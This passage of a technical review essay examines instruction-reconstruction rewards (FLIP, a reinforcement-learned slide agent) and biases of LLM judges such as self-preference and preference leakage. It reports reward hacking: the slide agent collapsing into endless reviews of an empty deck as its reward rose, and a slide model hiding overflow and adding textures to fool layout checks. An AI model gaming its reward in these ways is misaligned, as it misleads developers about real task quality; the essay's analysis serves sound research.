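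The released Olmo 3 model, which had full reinforcement learning training, remains slightly ahead on average. Its lead comes from IFEval, where it scored 85.6 and the better FLIP run scored 81.3. FLIP with the larger reward model beat the released model on GPQA, IFBench and Minerva Math.

### Long responses and the generation–validation gap

FLIP's advantage over judging grows with the length of the responses. Wang and colleagues selected the RewardBench 2 prompts whose four responses were all short, all medium or all long, so that length couldn't show which response was best. FLIP did best in all three groups, with its biggest lead on long responses. The researchers suggest that a longer response contains more clues to its instruction and so fits fewer other instructions. The comparison doesn't separate length from subject, though, so if many of the long responses come from the Focus subset,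 the effect of that subset would look like an effect of length.

A reward that works best on long responses might teach a model to pad its answers. Wang and colleagues argue that extra text helps only if it is on topic, because a digression would change the reconstructed instruction. They also say that responses did not get longer during the GRPO runs, but give no figures.

Wang and colleagues attribute FLIP's success to the gap between how well language models generate text and how well they validate it. People usually have to understand a kind of writing before they can produce it, but language models are trained directly to produce text that resembles an expert's. According to the "generative AI paradox", an idea the researchers take from a 2024 paper, a model's ability to produce such text can exceed its ability to understand it.

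If this explanation is right and the gap between generation and validation is wider in small models, FLIP's advantage should shrink as models grow. Its relative lead over the best judge did fall, from 75% for models with about 1 billion parameters to 27% for those with about 4 or 7 billion. But better generation should also help on every subset, and among usable replies FLIP has a clear lead only on Focus. This could be because writing good instructions doesn't help when the error leaves no trace in them, as with the triangle. In that case, though, the design of Focus could account for most of FLIP's lead without any general gap. A more direct test would measure the gap in each of the 13 models and check whether those with the widest gap gain the most from FLIP.

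### Later work on reconstruction

Wang and colleagues have published their training prompts and the scripts for both kinds of run, so other researchers can repeat the comparison. *PTP* (2026), a later study of recovering prompts from a model's output, found that prompting a capable model wasn't enough for exact recovery and that a model trained for the task did much better. FLIP relies on prompting alone, so a trained reconstructor might make its scores more precise, though it would still miss any error that doesn't change the reconstructed instruction.

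*Cycle-Consistent Search* (An, Yuan et al., 2026) uses reconstruction to train AI agents that answer questions by searching for information. Its reconstructor reads the record of the search instead of the final answer. Suppose the question is about the population of the city where the architect of the Burj Khalifa was born. A good search finds the architect, Adrian Smith, then Chicago, then its population. An agent that looks up the building's structural engineer instead finds Fulton, Missouri, and the reconstructor infers a question about the engineer. A factual mistake during the search is therefore more likely to change the reconstructed question, a sensitivity that FLIP lacks on Factuality.

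The agent's search queries often repeat the question's wording, so the method replaces names in them with labels such as "location", and the reconstructor has to fill in the names from the search results. A 7-billion-parameter agent trained this way averaged 60.6% accuracy on seven sets of questions, compared with 54.5% when the names were left visible. Training on a rubric-based judge's scores gave 58.0%, and training on the correct answers gave 60.1%.

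Reconstruction also beat the judge with two other agents, by 63.6% to 57.9% and by 66.2% to 62.4%. The second result is less reliable, because that agent, the largest of the three, did equally well or better with the judge on five of the seven sets. Nearly all of the judge's average deficit comes from TriviaQA, where the agent's accuracy with the judge was unusually low.

An and colleagues also tested the two smaller agents on open-ended research questions, which require long reports with evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the reports against detailed rubrics. Agents trained on reconstruction scored 10% and 8% higher, in relative terms, than agents trained on the judge's marks. They also beat agents trained on correct answers, by 14% and 20%, perhaps because learning to find a single short answer prepares an agent poorly for writing a report.

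## What happened when it was used to train a slide-making agent

An and colleagues' agents searched for information and wrote up an answer. Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam trained an agent for a longer task, in which it researches a topic, plans a slide deck, writes and revises the slides, and decides when the deck is finished. The reconstruction score made up a fifth of each deck's score. Training raised the agent's overall score by a third, but the published figures suggest that the agent mostly learned to finish its decks, and that the finished decks improved little or not at all.

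### Fourteen tools and six rewards

The agent has up to 35 turns to make a deck, and on each turn it calls one of 14 tools. One tool searches the web and another opens a page. Two write and revise an outline, and three create slides, edit them and set the visual theme. Five more read, delete, reorder, duplicate and insert slides, and the last two review the deck and declare it finished. The agent writes each call in JSON. It never sees a picture of its slides, because the environment replies only with a line or two of text, including the number of slides so far and the number of turns left.

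One brief is for a ten-slide deck pitching a start-up called ChainMind AI to venture capitalists. It supplies facts for the deck, including the company's annual recurring revenue ($4.2 million), its growth (312% in a year) and the investment it wants ($25 million). The language model isn't prompted to recover any of these figures, so the reconstruction score doesn't measure whether the deck states them correctly.

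The overall score runs from 0 to 1 and is a weighted average of six components:

| Component | Weight | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | 1.0 | titles, number of sections, word count, empty sections |
| Rendering | 2.0 | whether the deck has enough slides and they display properly |
| HTML design | 1.5 | Claude Opus 4.6's mark for each slide's code |
| Visual design | 1.5 | Claude Opus 4.6's mark for a screenshot of each slide |
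| Content | 2.0 | topic words, overlap with the agent's research, repeated slides, coverage of the outline |
| Reconstruction | 2.0 | match between the real brief and the reconstructed one |

The content component also gives credit for slides that mention words from the topic, so the topic's wording matters more than the reconstruction formula suggests. Together, the two components base about 19% of the overall score on those words. The only check on factual accuracy, which compares the slides with the agent's own search results, is worth 5%.

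The environment also calculates a reward after every turn:

$$r_{\text{step}} = (Q_{\text{new}} - Q_{\text{old}}) + r_{\text{action}}$$

$Q$ is the overall score of the deck so far. An edit that raises $Q$ from 0.40 to 0.45 earns 0.05, so the reward shows which of the 20 or 30 actions in an episode helped. The second term is +0.01 for a successful call, −0.02 for a failed one and +0.1 for successfully declaring the deck finished. Over a whole episode, the changes in quality add up to the quality of the final deck. Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam cite a 1999 theorem by Ng, Harada and Russell, which implies that rewarding changes in this way doesn't alter which behaviour earns the most reward. The theorem doesn't cover the second term, which rewards or penalises the action itself.

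The researchers started from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open coding model, and trained about 0.5% of its weights. The training prompts came from 48 recorded episodes in which Claude Opus 4.6 had made decks with the same tools. The Qwen model wrote two outputs for each prompt, and GRPO reinforced the better one. The researchers chose the version trained for 200 steps for the main tests.

### Better decks, or more of them?

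The model's overall score on 48 business briefs rose from 0.544 before training to 0.724 afterwards, compared with 0.794 for Claude Opus 4.6. Its reconstruction score rose from 0.412 to 0.530, compared with 0.616 for Opus, and the other five components rose too. Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam describe the trained model as reaching 91.2% of Opus's quality.

However, the number of decks the model finished also rose, from 34 to 46 out of 48. These completion rates, 0.708 and 0.958, exactly match the model's average rendering scores before and after training, probably because every finished deck got full marks for rendering and every unfinished one got zero. The slide counts fit this explanation. The model made an average of 5.2 slides per brief before training and 7.0 afterwards. Dividing each average by its completion rate gives 7.3, which is also the average for the models that finished every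 deck. The failed runs therefore seem to have produced almost no slides, and a deck without slides would presumably score zero on everything.

If so, dividing a model's average score by its completion rate gives the average for the decks it finished. The paper doesn't make this calculation, but its tables contain the necessary figures:

| Model | Decks finished | Overall, all briefs | Overall, finished decks | Reconstruction, all briefs | Reconstruction, finished decks |
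|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B before training | 34 | 0.544 | 0.77 | 0.412 | 0.58 |
| Qwen 7B after training | 46 | 0.724 | 0.76 | 0.530 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48 | 0.794 | 0.79 | 0.616 | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48 | 0.775 | 0.78 | 0.567 | 0.57 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 48 | 0.779 | 0.78 | 0.615 | 0.62 |
| GPT OSS 120B | 15 | 0.249 | 0.80 | 0.199 | 0.64 |

By this calculation, the finished decks were on average no better after training. Scores for reconstruction fell by about 0.03 and for content by 0.04, while those for structure and visual design rose by less than 0.01. If the model had finished 46 decks of the same quality as before training, its overall score would have been 0.74, slightly higher than its actual score.

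The six models' finished decks score within about 0.04 of each other, so the published ranking mostly reflects how often each model finished. GPT OSS 120B ranks last because it usually failed to write its tool calls in the required format, but the 15 decks it finished have the highest average score. Even the untrained Qwen model could do well when it finished. On a brief about edge computing, it scored 0.781, ahead of both Claude models and behind only its trained version.

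These averages could hide a small improvement, because the extra briefs that the trained model finished may have been harder. For example, if 12 extra decks averaged 0.66, the other 34 could have improved by 0.02. The results for individual briefs slightly support this. The trained model beat the untrained one on 34 briefs, tied on 2 and lost on 12. At least 12 of its wins must be on briefs that the untrained model never finished, and the ties are probably the two briefs that neither model finished. That leaves 22 wins and 12 losses on the briefs that both finished, though chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in eight.

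A direct comparison on those shared briefs would be more informative. Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam have released the SlideRL data set, which contains all 288 test episodes (48 briefs for each of six models) with every tool call, step reward and quality score. Anyone can use it to check whether unfinished decks scored zero and whether quality improved among the decks that both versions finished.

### No run without the reconstruction reward

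The study doesn't show that the reconstruction reward caused any small improvement in the finished decks, because Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam report no run without it. A run with the reward's weight set to zero would have shown whether the model drifts off topic more often without it. Reconstruction accounts for 0.024 of the 0.180 rise in the overall score, and that part could come entirely from finishing more decks.

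They also report no human ratings. They exported the decks for manual review, but the published quality scores all come from the same six components that define the training reward. A higher score therefore shows that the model became better at earning its reward, but the study has no data on whether a board of directors would prefer the new decks.

The model may also have been trained on the test briefs, since training used 48 expert episodes, testing used 48 briefs, and the paper doesn't describe a held-out set. But in an earlier run the model trained on only three expert episodes, and after 200 steps it finished 82.4% of its decks with an overall score of 0.689. Most of the improvement therefore seems not to depend on having seen the test briefs. That run must have had a somewhat different test, because no whole number of decks out of 48 gives 82.4%. Its scoring also seems to have differed.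 If unfinished decks scored zero, finished decks would have averaged 0.689 / 0.824, or about 0.84, which is implausibly far above Opus. This suggests that unfinished decks earned something in that test. The same calculation is more trustworthy for the main results, where the rendering scores and slide counts support it.

### The collapse after 200 steps

Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam let the main run continue to 1,000 steps. At step 200 the model still finished nearly every deck, but at step 300 it finished none. It took two useful actions and then called the review tool for the remaining 33 turns. By step 1,000 it was repeatedly reviewing an empty deck, as described earlier.

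Meanwhile the average training reward kept rising, from −0.95 in the first 50 steps to −0.66 just before step 200 and about −0.1 after step 400. A developer watching only this curve would have seen steady progress. The rewards still varied widely around step 300, which the two researchers at first took as a sign of healthy variety in the model's behaviour. When they tested the model, they found the variety was left over from the original Qwen model.

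They blame the bonus for successful actions. Writing a slide can fail but reviewing never does, so 35 reviews reliably earn 0.35. But a typical finished deck would have earned about 1.0 over an episode (roughly 0.72 for quality, 0.1 for finishing and 0.2 for successful calls). Endless reviewing is therefore attractive only if training optimizes one turn at a time.

Training seems to have done that. In Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam's pseudo-code for the training reward, a program resets the environment, looks for a tool call in the model's output and runs it. The reward is −2 if the program can't find a valid call, −1 if the call fails, and the deck's overall score if it succeeds. The pseudo-code doesn't include the 0.01 bonus, but a tool that can't fail is still the safest choice, because reviewing an empty deck earns 0 and a failed call earns −1.

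The reset may have made other tools riskier than they should have been. If a prompt comes from the middle of one of Opus's episodes but the environment has been reset to an empty deck, a sensible call to edit slide 4 will fail. This would help explain why the average reward was still about −0.6 around step 200, even though the same model could finish 46 of 48 decks in testing.

Judging by the training log, the reconstruction score may have hardly affected training. A call that successfully makes a slide should earn a positive reward, but the highest value in the log is exactly 0. Allowing for rounding, all the minimum and maximum values are multiples of 1/16, as they would be if each were an average of 16 rewards of −2, −1 or 0. The log only summarises the run, mostly in blocks of 50 steps, so some positive rewards could be missing from it. But if they were as rare as they appear, the model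 learned mainly to write calls that didn't fail, which would explain why it finished more decks without making better ones.

### Why two outputs per prompt are too few

Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam give two other causes for the collapse. One is that they didn't use a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model's behaviour moves away from the original model's. GRPO's cap restricts each update, but hundreds of small updates can still move a model far from the original.

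The other is that they used only two outputs per prompt. Suppose the better output scores $d$ points more than the other. The mean lies halfway between them, so each score is $d/2$ from the mean, and the standard deviation is also $d/2$. The advantages are

$$A_{\text{better}} = \frac{d/2}{d/2} = +1, \qquad A_{\text{worse}} = \frac{-d/2}{d/2} = -1$$

The gap $d$ cancels out, but a larger group keeps some information about the gaps between scores. With scores of 0.81, 0.80, 0.30 and 0.20, the advantages are +1.01, +0.97, −0.81 and −1.17, so training treats the top two almost alike.

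Random variation in the scores makes this worse. Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam estimate it at about 0.03 for the overall score, less than for reconstruction alone because three of the six components hardly vary. If two decks really differ by 0.02, the worse one will score higher about a third of the time, and training will then reinforce it at full strength. The researchers suggest using four to eight outputs.

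Small groups also make a collapse hard to reverse. When the model answers a prompt with two reviews of an empty deck, both score 0, so both advantages are zero and nothing in that group pushes the model back towards making slides.

### A slide study with human ratings

*AeSlides* (Pan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) makes several of the comparisons that Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam's study lacks, although its reward doesn't involve reconstruction. The reward comes from programs that measure four layout faults in a rendered slide: proportions other than the standard 16:9, too much empty space, overlapping elements and a lopsided layout. To find empty space, a program looks for areas where neighbouring pixels hardly differ.

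Their task is also narrower. The model, GLM-4.7-Flash, receives the request, the research and the earlier slides, and only has to write the next slide. The researchers trained it with GRPO on 5,704 such prompts, with eight outputs per prompt, and tested it on 1,032 prompts from other decks. The share of slides with roughly the right proportions rose from 36% to 85%, and the measures of the other three faults fell by 28% to 44%.

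People then rated the layouts without knowing which model had made each slide. The average rating rose from 3.31 to 3.56, slightly above the 3.44 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Pan and colleagues also trained the same model using scores from GPT-5-mini as the reward. The average human rating was 3.31 when GPT-5-mini scored the HTML code and 3.35 when it scored a picture of the slide, so raters saw little or no benefit from this training.

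The researchers tested each part of the reward by removing it and training again. Without the reward for proportions, only 39% of slides had roughly the right shape, barely more than before training. The same test on the reconstruction reward would show whether it makes briefs easier to recover, and human ratings would show whether people prefer the resulting decks.

The results with GPT-5-mini are also relevant to the slide agent's reward, 30% of which comes from Claude Opus's marks for design. GPT-5-mini gave all eight slides the same mark in about 30% of groups, which left GRPO nothing to learn from. When slides were scored by measured faults instead, this happened in only 0.14% of groups. Marks from GPT-5.2, a stronger model, correlated only weakly with human ratings (0.22). Pan and colleagues didn't test Claude Opus 4.6, which may be a better judge of slides.

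Their model also learned to exploit the reward. It used formatting commands that hid overflowing content, which kept the slide's proportions correct, and it added textured backgrounds to make empty areas look full. The researchers changed the programs to ignore the commands, remove background images and blur fine textures. They preferred this to adding penalties, which had made the model abandon whole styles of layout. They also kept a KL penalty. Removing it raised the total reward from 3.35 to 3.89, but the model fell back on a few conservative templates. This is a milder form of the narrowing that ended with the slide agent calling a single tool.

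Their data also suggest that a reconstruction reward may have few faults to catch. Before choosing the four faults, they had six annotators check 2,068 slides for 21 kinds of problem. The annotators found the wrong proportions in 56% of slides and too much empty space in 46.5%, but content that didn't match the user's request in only 0.1%. Reconstruction is best at detecting work on the wrong subject, so it would have had almost nothing to detect in these slides. A small model that has to research and plan a whole deck may drift off topic more often, and Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam attribute their trained model's lower reconstruction score to occasional drift. But among finished decks, its score was only about 0.06 below Opus's, and differences in wording alone could produce that gap.

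## Which weaknesses of LLM judges carry over

The slide agent's reward depends on language models in two ways. Claude Opus 4.6 marks the slides' design, as an ordinary judge would, and a reconstructor guesses the brief. Researchers have found many systematic errors, or *biases*, in LLM judges. A bias could enter a reconstruction score through the reconstructor's guess, or through the comparison function if a language model rates how well the two briefs match.

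Few researchers have tested reconstructors for these biases, so most of the entries in this table are inferences from work on judges:

| Weakness of judges | Through the reconstructor | Through the comparison function | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preference: favouring its own or related models' outputs | possible, if it decodes its own family's habits more easily | only if a related model rates the match | inferred |
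| Preference leakage: favouring models trained on its outputs | possible, for the same reason | only if a related model rates the match | inferred |
| Leniency: giving higher marks than careful people would | yes, by guessing what the artefact leaves out | only if a model rates the match | partly measured, in a related method |
| Length bias: favouring longer answers | limited | word overlap penalises long reconstructions | one measured result, without figures |
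| Position bias: favouring an answer for its place in the order | no, with one artefact at a time | possible, if a model reads both briefs | follows from the design |

### Self-preference, after allowing for quality

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) provides the best-known evidence of self-preference. Models compared summaries of news articles, and the models that were better at recognising their own summaries also tended to favour them more.

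A model may prefer its own work because that work is actually better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore measures self-preference as the difference between the score a judge gives its own response and the score the same response gets from independent "gold" judgements.

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) identified a second problem. A model that has answered a question wrongly often can't tell which of two answers is right, so it may choose its own wrong answer about half the time by guessing. To correct for this, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and asked the judge to choose again. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers with an average probability of 62%, only 19 points higher than for other models' wrong answers.

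Across 37,448 comparisons, 10.4% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured remained after this correction. In a repeat of the summary experiment, none remained, and GPT-4 gave its own inferior summaries about 20 points less support than other models' inferior ones. The repeat was small, with 59 inferior summaries from one collection of articles and 104 from another, and GPT-5, which comes from the same company as GPT-4, judged which summaries were inferior.

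The cleanest tests of self-preference use tasks that a program can check. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave 12 judges one criterion at a time, such as "no commas", and counted how often each judge passed answers that had failed it. They divided each judge's error rate on its own answers by its error rate on unrelated models' answers. The ratio is 1 if the judge has no self-preference, even if it is lenient to every model.

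On IFEval, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two differed clearly from 1. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, most were clearly above 1. GPT-5's was 20, but 97% of its verdicts there were right, so this large ratio probably compares two small error rates. On the medical benchmark HealthBench, where no program checks the answers, GPT-5 rated its own performance about 4 points higher than a committee of judges did.

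The preference can extend to other models in the judge's family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four model families compare answers from the same four families, in every combination. Each family's answers got more support from that family's judge than from the other three judges. The difference ranged from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma, with an average of 6.7. Allowing for human verdicts on the answers' quality didn't reduce the effect.

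Familiarity may explain much of the family effect. The judges assigned each token of a related model's answer about twice the probability they assigned to tokens in other answers. Controlling for this familiarity reduced the family effect by 61%, although Awuni and colleagues caution that the reduction doesn't prove familiarity causes the effect.

Telling a judge who produced the work can also bias its scores. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), models made selections instead of writing text, so their writing style couldn't influence the scores. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know who had made a selection. But they scored a selection higher when it was labeled as their own and lower when it was labeled as another model's, whether or not the label was true. A reconstructor doesn't give a score that such a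 label could shift, and FLIP's prompt doesn't mention an author.

### When the reconstructor is a relative of the generator

Removing the labels leaves in place the habits that related models share. Suppose one company's models often end a board presentation with a slide headed "Decisions required". A reconstructor from the same company may infer from this heading that the audience is a board, while another company's model infers a project meeting. The deck then scores higher with the first reconstructor, though it is no clearer to an actual director.

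The earlier argument about mutual information leads to the same prediction. A reconstructor's average log-probability for the real brief is lower than an ideal reader's by the mismatch between their probabilities. The ideal reader's probabilities are based on exactly how often this generator would write this deck for each possible brief. A reconstructor with training data similar to the generator's probably estimates those frequencies more accurately than an unrelated one does, so its mismatch should be smaller and its score higher.

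Research on recovering prompts offers mixed evidence about how well a reconstructor handles text from a model it wasn't trained on. The model in *PTP*, trained on a small Qwen model's responses, was much worse at recovering exact prompts from GPT-4o's responses, although its guesses remained fairly close in meaning. Part of the drop may come from the two models splitting text into tokens differently, which matters for a method that reads tokens backwards but not for an ordinary reconstructor. *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (2024) reports better results for a model trained on GPT-3.5's outputs. Given other models' outputs, it produced prompts very similar, though not necessarily identical, to the real ones without further training.

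*An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) also reports stable recovery across models, and attributes it to the similarity of their responses, especially within a family such as Llama. In *Rep2Text* (2025), recovery was not necessarily easier when the decoder came from the same family as the model being decoded. But that method decodes a model's internal state, so it is weaker evidence about recovery from text.

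These studies suggest that changing the model family affects the exact wording of a recovered prompt more than its meaning. If the same is true of reconstructors, the choice of family will affect scores more when the comparison function counts words than when it compares meanings.

A direct test would have several reconstructors read the same decks from several generators. The score $S$ that reconstructor $r$ gives to the decks of generator $g$ can be split into four parts:

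$$S(r,g) = \mu + a_r + b_g + \gamma_{rg}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_r$ is how good the reconstructor is at recovering briefs from anyone's decks, and $b_g$ is how easily any reconstructor can recover a brief from this generator's decks. What remains, $\gamma_{rg}$, is peculiar to the pair. A family effect would appear as a positive $\gamma$ for related pairs. With invented scores for two families, the results might be:

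| | Decks by family A | Decks by family B |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructor from family A | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Reconstructor from family B | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Sharing a model family with the reconstructor raises a deck's score by 0.03 on average, since related pairs average 0.56 and unrelated pairs 0.53. Family A's decks gain 0.10 from a related reconstructor while family B's lose 0.04, because A's model is the better reconstructor of the two. A reconstructor can give every deck a high score, so the comparison has to correct for differences in reconstructor ability. Awuni and colleagues didn't need this correction because each of their judges divided a fixed amount of support among the candidates.

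The SlideRL data set would be a convenient place to start, because it contains work by Qwen, Claude, Llama and GPT models on the same 48 briefs. A researcher would need only the finished decks and a reconstructor from each family. GPT OSS finished only 15 decks, so the scores for its decks would be the least certain.

A family effect would do less harm in training than in a ranking of different models. All the outputs in a GRPO group come from one generator, so a bonus that applies equally to all of them cancels out. But if some decks are more typical of the family than others, they would get a larger bonus, and training would gradually push the generator towards outputs typical of the family. Wang and colleagues trained an Olmo model with Qwen reconstructors, so their results can't depend on the generator and reconstructor sharing a family.

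### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a model trained on its outputs, even if the two come from different companies. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named and measured this bias in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained separate copies of two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers. The three large models then judged contests between the trained copies.

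The leakage score is the percentage by which a student's win rate with its own teacher as judge exceeds its average win rate across the two teachers. If a student wins 60% of contests when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher does, the average is 50%. The 10-point excess is 20% of that average, so the leakage score is 20%. With GPT-4o and Gemini as the teachers, the score was 23.6% for the Mistral students and 27.9% for the Qwen students. With GPT-4o and Llama, it was close to zero, so the bias doesn't appear with every pair of teachers.

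Leakage was weaker when the judge was related to the teacher but not the same model. For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the leakage score fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when the judges were GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are from the same series as the teachers, and to 2.8% with more distant members of the same families. Leakage also depended on how the students learned. The score was 5.2% when students learned only from the teachers' preferences between pairs of the students' own answers, and −2.7% when a student saw four of the teacher's answers in its prompt without any training.

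The judges guessed authorship no better than chance, so they didn't seem to recognise their own students. But a small classifier trained for the purpose could identify which of the three teachers a student had learned from, with 82% accuracy. Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove one kind of clue at a time. In contests between the students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the leakage score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when the distinctive style was removed, 9.8% when the formatting was removed and 11.2% when the wording was changed.

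Nobody has repeated this experiment with reconstructors, but the same clues could affect them differently. A distinctive sentence rhythm may raise a judge's score without helping a reconstructor recover the brief. Wording might matter more for a reconstructor than for a judge, especially if the teacher also wrote the briefs. If a reconstructor tends to write "optimization" where others write "cutting", it will score better on word overlap when the real brief uses "optimization". Developers can reduce this risk by having people, or an unrelated model, write the briefs.

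### A generous judge and a charitable guess

LLM judges are often lenient, but not always. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o graded other models' answers to the written exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, which hears disputes over public contracts. It had the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis, yet its marks were uniformly higher than the human committee's. The two agreed fairly well on style and language but disagreed on substance, where GPT-4o overlooked many of the legal and logical weaknesses the committee had found.

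Two later legal studies had different results. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a model judge passed 62.1% of answers to questions about statutes, while two human raters passed 72.0%, partly because the judge failed some answers that were right but short on detail. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, GPT-5.4-mini's average mark was within 0.01 points of the average from human graders who didn't know who had written the work. But its mark on a typical answer was off from theirs by 10.8 points, so a judge that isn't lenient overall can still be much too generous to some answers and too harsh on others. Being equally generous to every output for a brief has no effect under GRPO, but errors that vary from answer to answer can put the outputs in the wrong order.

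A reconstructor can fill gaps in the work with whatever a typical brief would contain. This resembles leniency in a judge, although the reconstructor gives no verdict. If a deck gives no hint of its audience, the reconstructor can still guess "executives", because many business decks are for executives. If the brief did specify executives, the deck gets credit for something it never conveyed. A deck for apprentices that gives no hint of its audience gets no such credit, so this guessing favours ordinary briefs over unusual ones.

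*Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* provides some direct evidence of gap-filling. Its model had learned to write prompts of about 200 tokens, and its recovered prompts tended to be about that long, condensing longer originals and elaborating shorter ones. A reconstructor that works from instructions alone has no such training, but its training data presumably included many ordinary requests, and its reconstructions may drift towards them.

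The form in the slide reward encourages this because it requires an audience even when the deck doesn't suggest one. In FLIP, the reconstructor writes only a single instruction, which can leave out the audience. A developer who prefers the form could let the reconstructor answer "unknown" and give no points for it.

The no-artefact baseline measures how much of the brief a reconstructor can guess without seeing a deck. A developer can check for guessing on a particular deck by removing one piece of evidence at a time. If the reconstructor still lists idle servers as a theme after the slides about them are removed from the cloud-cost deck, the points for that theme don't depend on the deck.

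A language model that compares the briefs can also be too lenient. It may accept "cloud strategy, for managers" as a close match for a brief about cutting cloud costs for the board, and if it gives nearly every pair 0.8 or 0.9, the scores no longer separate good decks from bad ones. Wang and colleagues found that ratings from a model picked the best response less often than word overlap did, but their test doesn't show whether leniency was the reason. One could find out by having people mark a sample of brief pairs as matching or not and comparing their pass rate with the model's.

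### Length and order

Zheng and colleagues documented a bias towards long answers in 2023, and judges still need correcting for it. Li and colleagues note that version 2.0 of the chatbot benchmark AlpacaEval was designed to reduce the effect of length on its results. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) puts the size of the bias at 10–20%, but this is a rough range in a summary of known biases, not a new measurement.

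A longer artefact can help a reconstructor too, because it may contain more clues. Once the reconstructor has recovered the whole brief, more text can't improve the guess, and it can lower the score by leading to extra words in the reconstruction, which F1 penalises.

In the earlier memo example, an eight-word reconstruction that recovered four of the instruction's seven words scored 0.53. If a longer memo leads to a 16-word reconstruction that shares five words with the instruction, the score drops to 0.43, even though the reconstructor has recovered one more word. This protection against padding depends on the reconstruction growing with the artefact. If the reconstructor summarises a padded memo in the same eight words, the score stays at 0.53.

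The only direct evidence on this point is Wang and colleagues' report that training with FLIP didn't make responses longer. A more precise test would add uninformative but on-topic sentences to existing responses and compare how FLIP's scores and a judge's scores change.

Position bias can be severe when a judge compares two answers. Awuni and colleagues showed every pair to their judges in both orders, and 55.4% of the time the judge changed its choice of winner when the order changed. Random errors alone can't easily explain such a high figure. If a judge really prefers one answer and chooses it with probability $p$ each time, the chance that its two choices differ is

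$$2p(1-p) \le 0.5$$

A judge choosing at random would reverse its verdict half the time when the two answers are swapped, so a rate above 50% suggests that the order affects its choice. Gemma reversed its verdict on 78.8% of pairs, the rate expected from a judge that picks the first answer about 88% of the time regardless of content.

A reconstructor reads only one artefact, so it can't favour one artefact over another because of their order. Judges that score each response in a separate prompt also avoid this bias, as do those in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) and the pointwise judges in Wang and colleagues' tests. Order within the artefact can still matter if the reconstructor relies heavily on the title slide and less on what follows. If a language model compares the briefs, its rating might also depend on which brief comes first. Averaging the ratings from both orders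 would remove most of that effect.

### Do wins over Opus rule out judge bias?

Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam considered the possibility that Claude Opus 4.6 had biased their results, and rejected it. Opus produced the 48 episodes from which they took the training prompts, and it marked the slides' design, which makes up 30% of the overall score. They say that it also judged the content component, although the formula for that component counts words and slides. Their trained model nevertheless scored higher than Opus on 12 of the 48 briefs and ranked first among all six models on five. They argue that any bias should have favoured Opus, so these wins rule out bias as an explanation. (They count only four wins over Opus among the five first places, but a model that ranks first outright must have beaten Opus on all five.)

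The conclusion doesn't follow, because Opus can lose on individual briefs even when a bias raises its average score. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, judges showed a clear bias toward their own family but gave it only 55% of the available support on average. If Opus's marks add 0.02 to the score of every Opus deck, the trained model will still win whenever its deck is better by more than that.

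The trained model's wins are also small. On the five briefs where it came first, it beat the runner-up by 0.048, 0.030, 0.011, 0.009 and 0.002. The authors estimate that the overall score varies randomly by about 0.03, which implies about 0.04 for the difference between two scores. A few wins this narrow among 48 briefs could easily be luck.

A bias also wouldn't necessarily favour Opus over the trained model. If the model picked up Opus's habits from the training prompts, Opus might mark the model's slides generously too. Li and colleagues' results suggest that this effect would be modest, because the model learned from the scores of its own continuations of Opus's episodes rather than by copying Opus's outputs directly. This is closer to the two set-ups where they found little or no leakage.

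The published scores are a better check than the count of wins. Dividing them by completion rates, as before, gives the average design marks for finished decks. The Qwen model's marks were about 0.69 for code and 0.56 for screenshots, before and after training. If training had taught the model to produce decks that Opus marks highly, these marks should have risen. Opus also gave the 15 finished GPT OSS decks slightly higher marks than its own decks (about 0.77 against 0.76 for code, and 0.59 against 0.57 for screenshots). Those 15 briefs may have been easier, but the comparison is evidence against a large, general preference for its own work.

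One pattern does fit a bias. Opus, Sonnet and Llama 4 Scout all finished every deck, so their marks need no adjustment:

| Marks from Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slide code | 0.761 | 0.727 | 0.660 |
| Screenshots | 0.568 | 0.550 | 0.546 |

The Claude models have a clear lead over Llama when Opus scores the code, but hardly any when it scores the finished slides. Claude may write tidier code, or Opus may prefer code that resembles its own. These figures can't distinguish the two explanations. The gap of 0.101 between Opus and Llama on code adds 0.015 to Opus's overall score, which is its entire lead over Llama. Scores for the same decks from a judge in a third model family and from some human raters would show how much of that lead is real.

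The reconstruction scores are harder to assess because Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam describe the reconstructor only as an LLM. Opus's decks scored 0.616, Llama's 0.615 and Sonnet's 0.567, so there is no sign of a Claude advantage. If the reconstructor was a Claude model, any family effect was probably small compared with other differences between the decks.

### Averaging reduces noise but not shared bias

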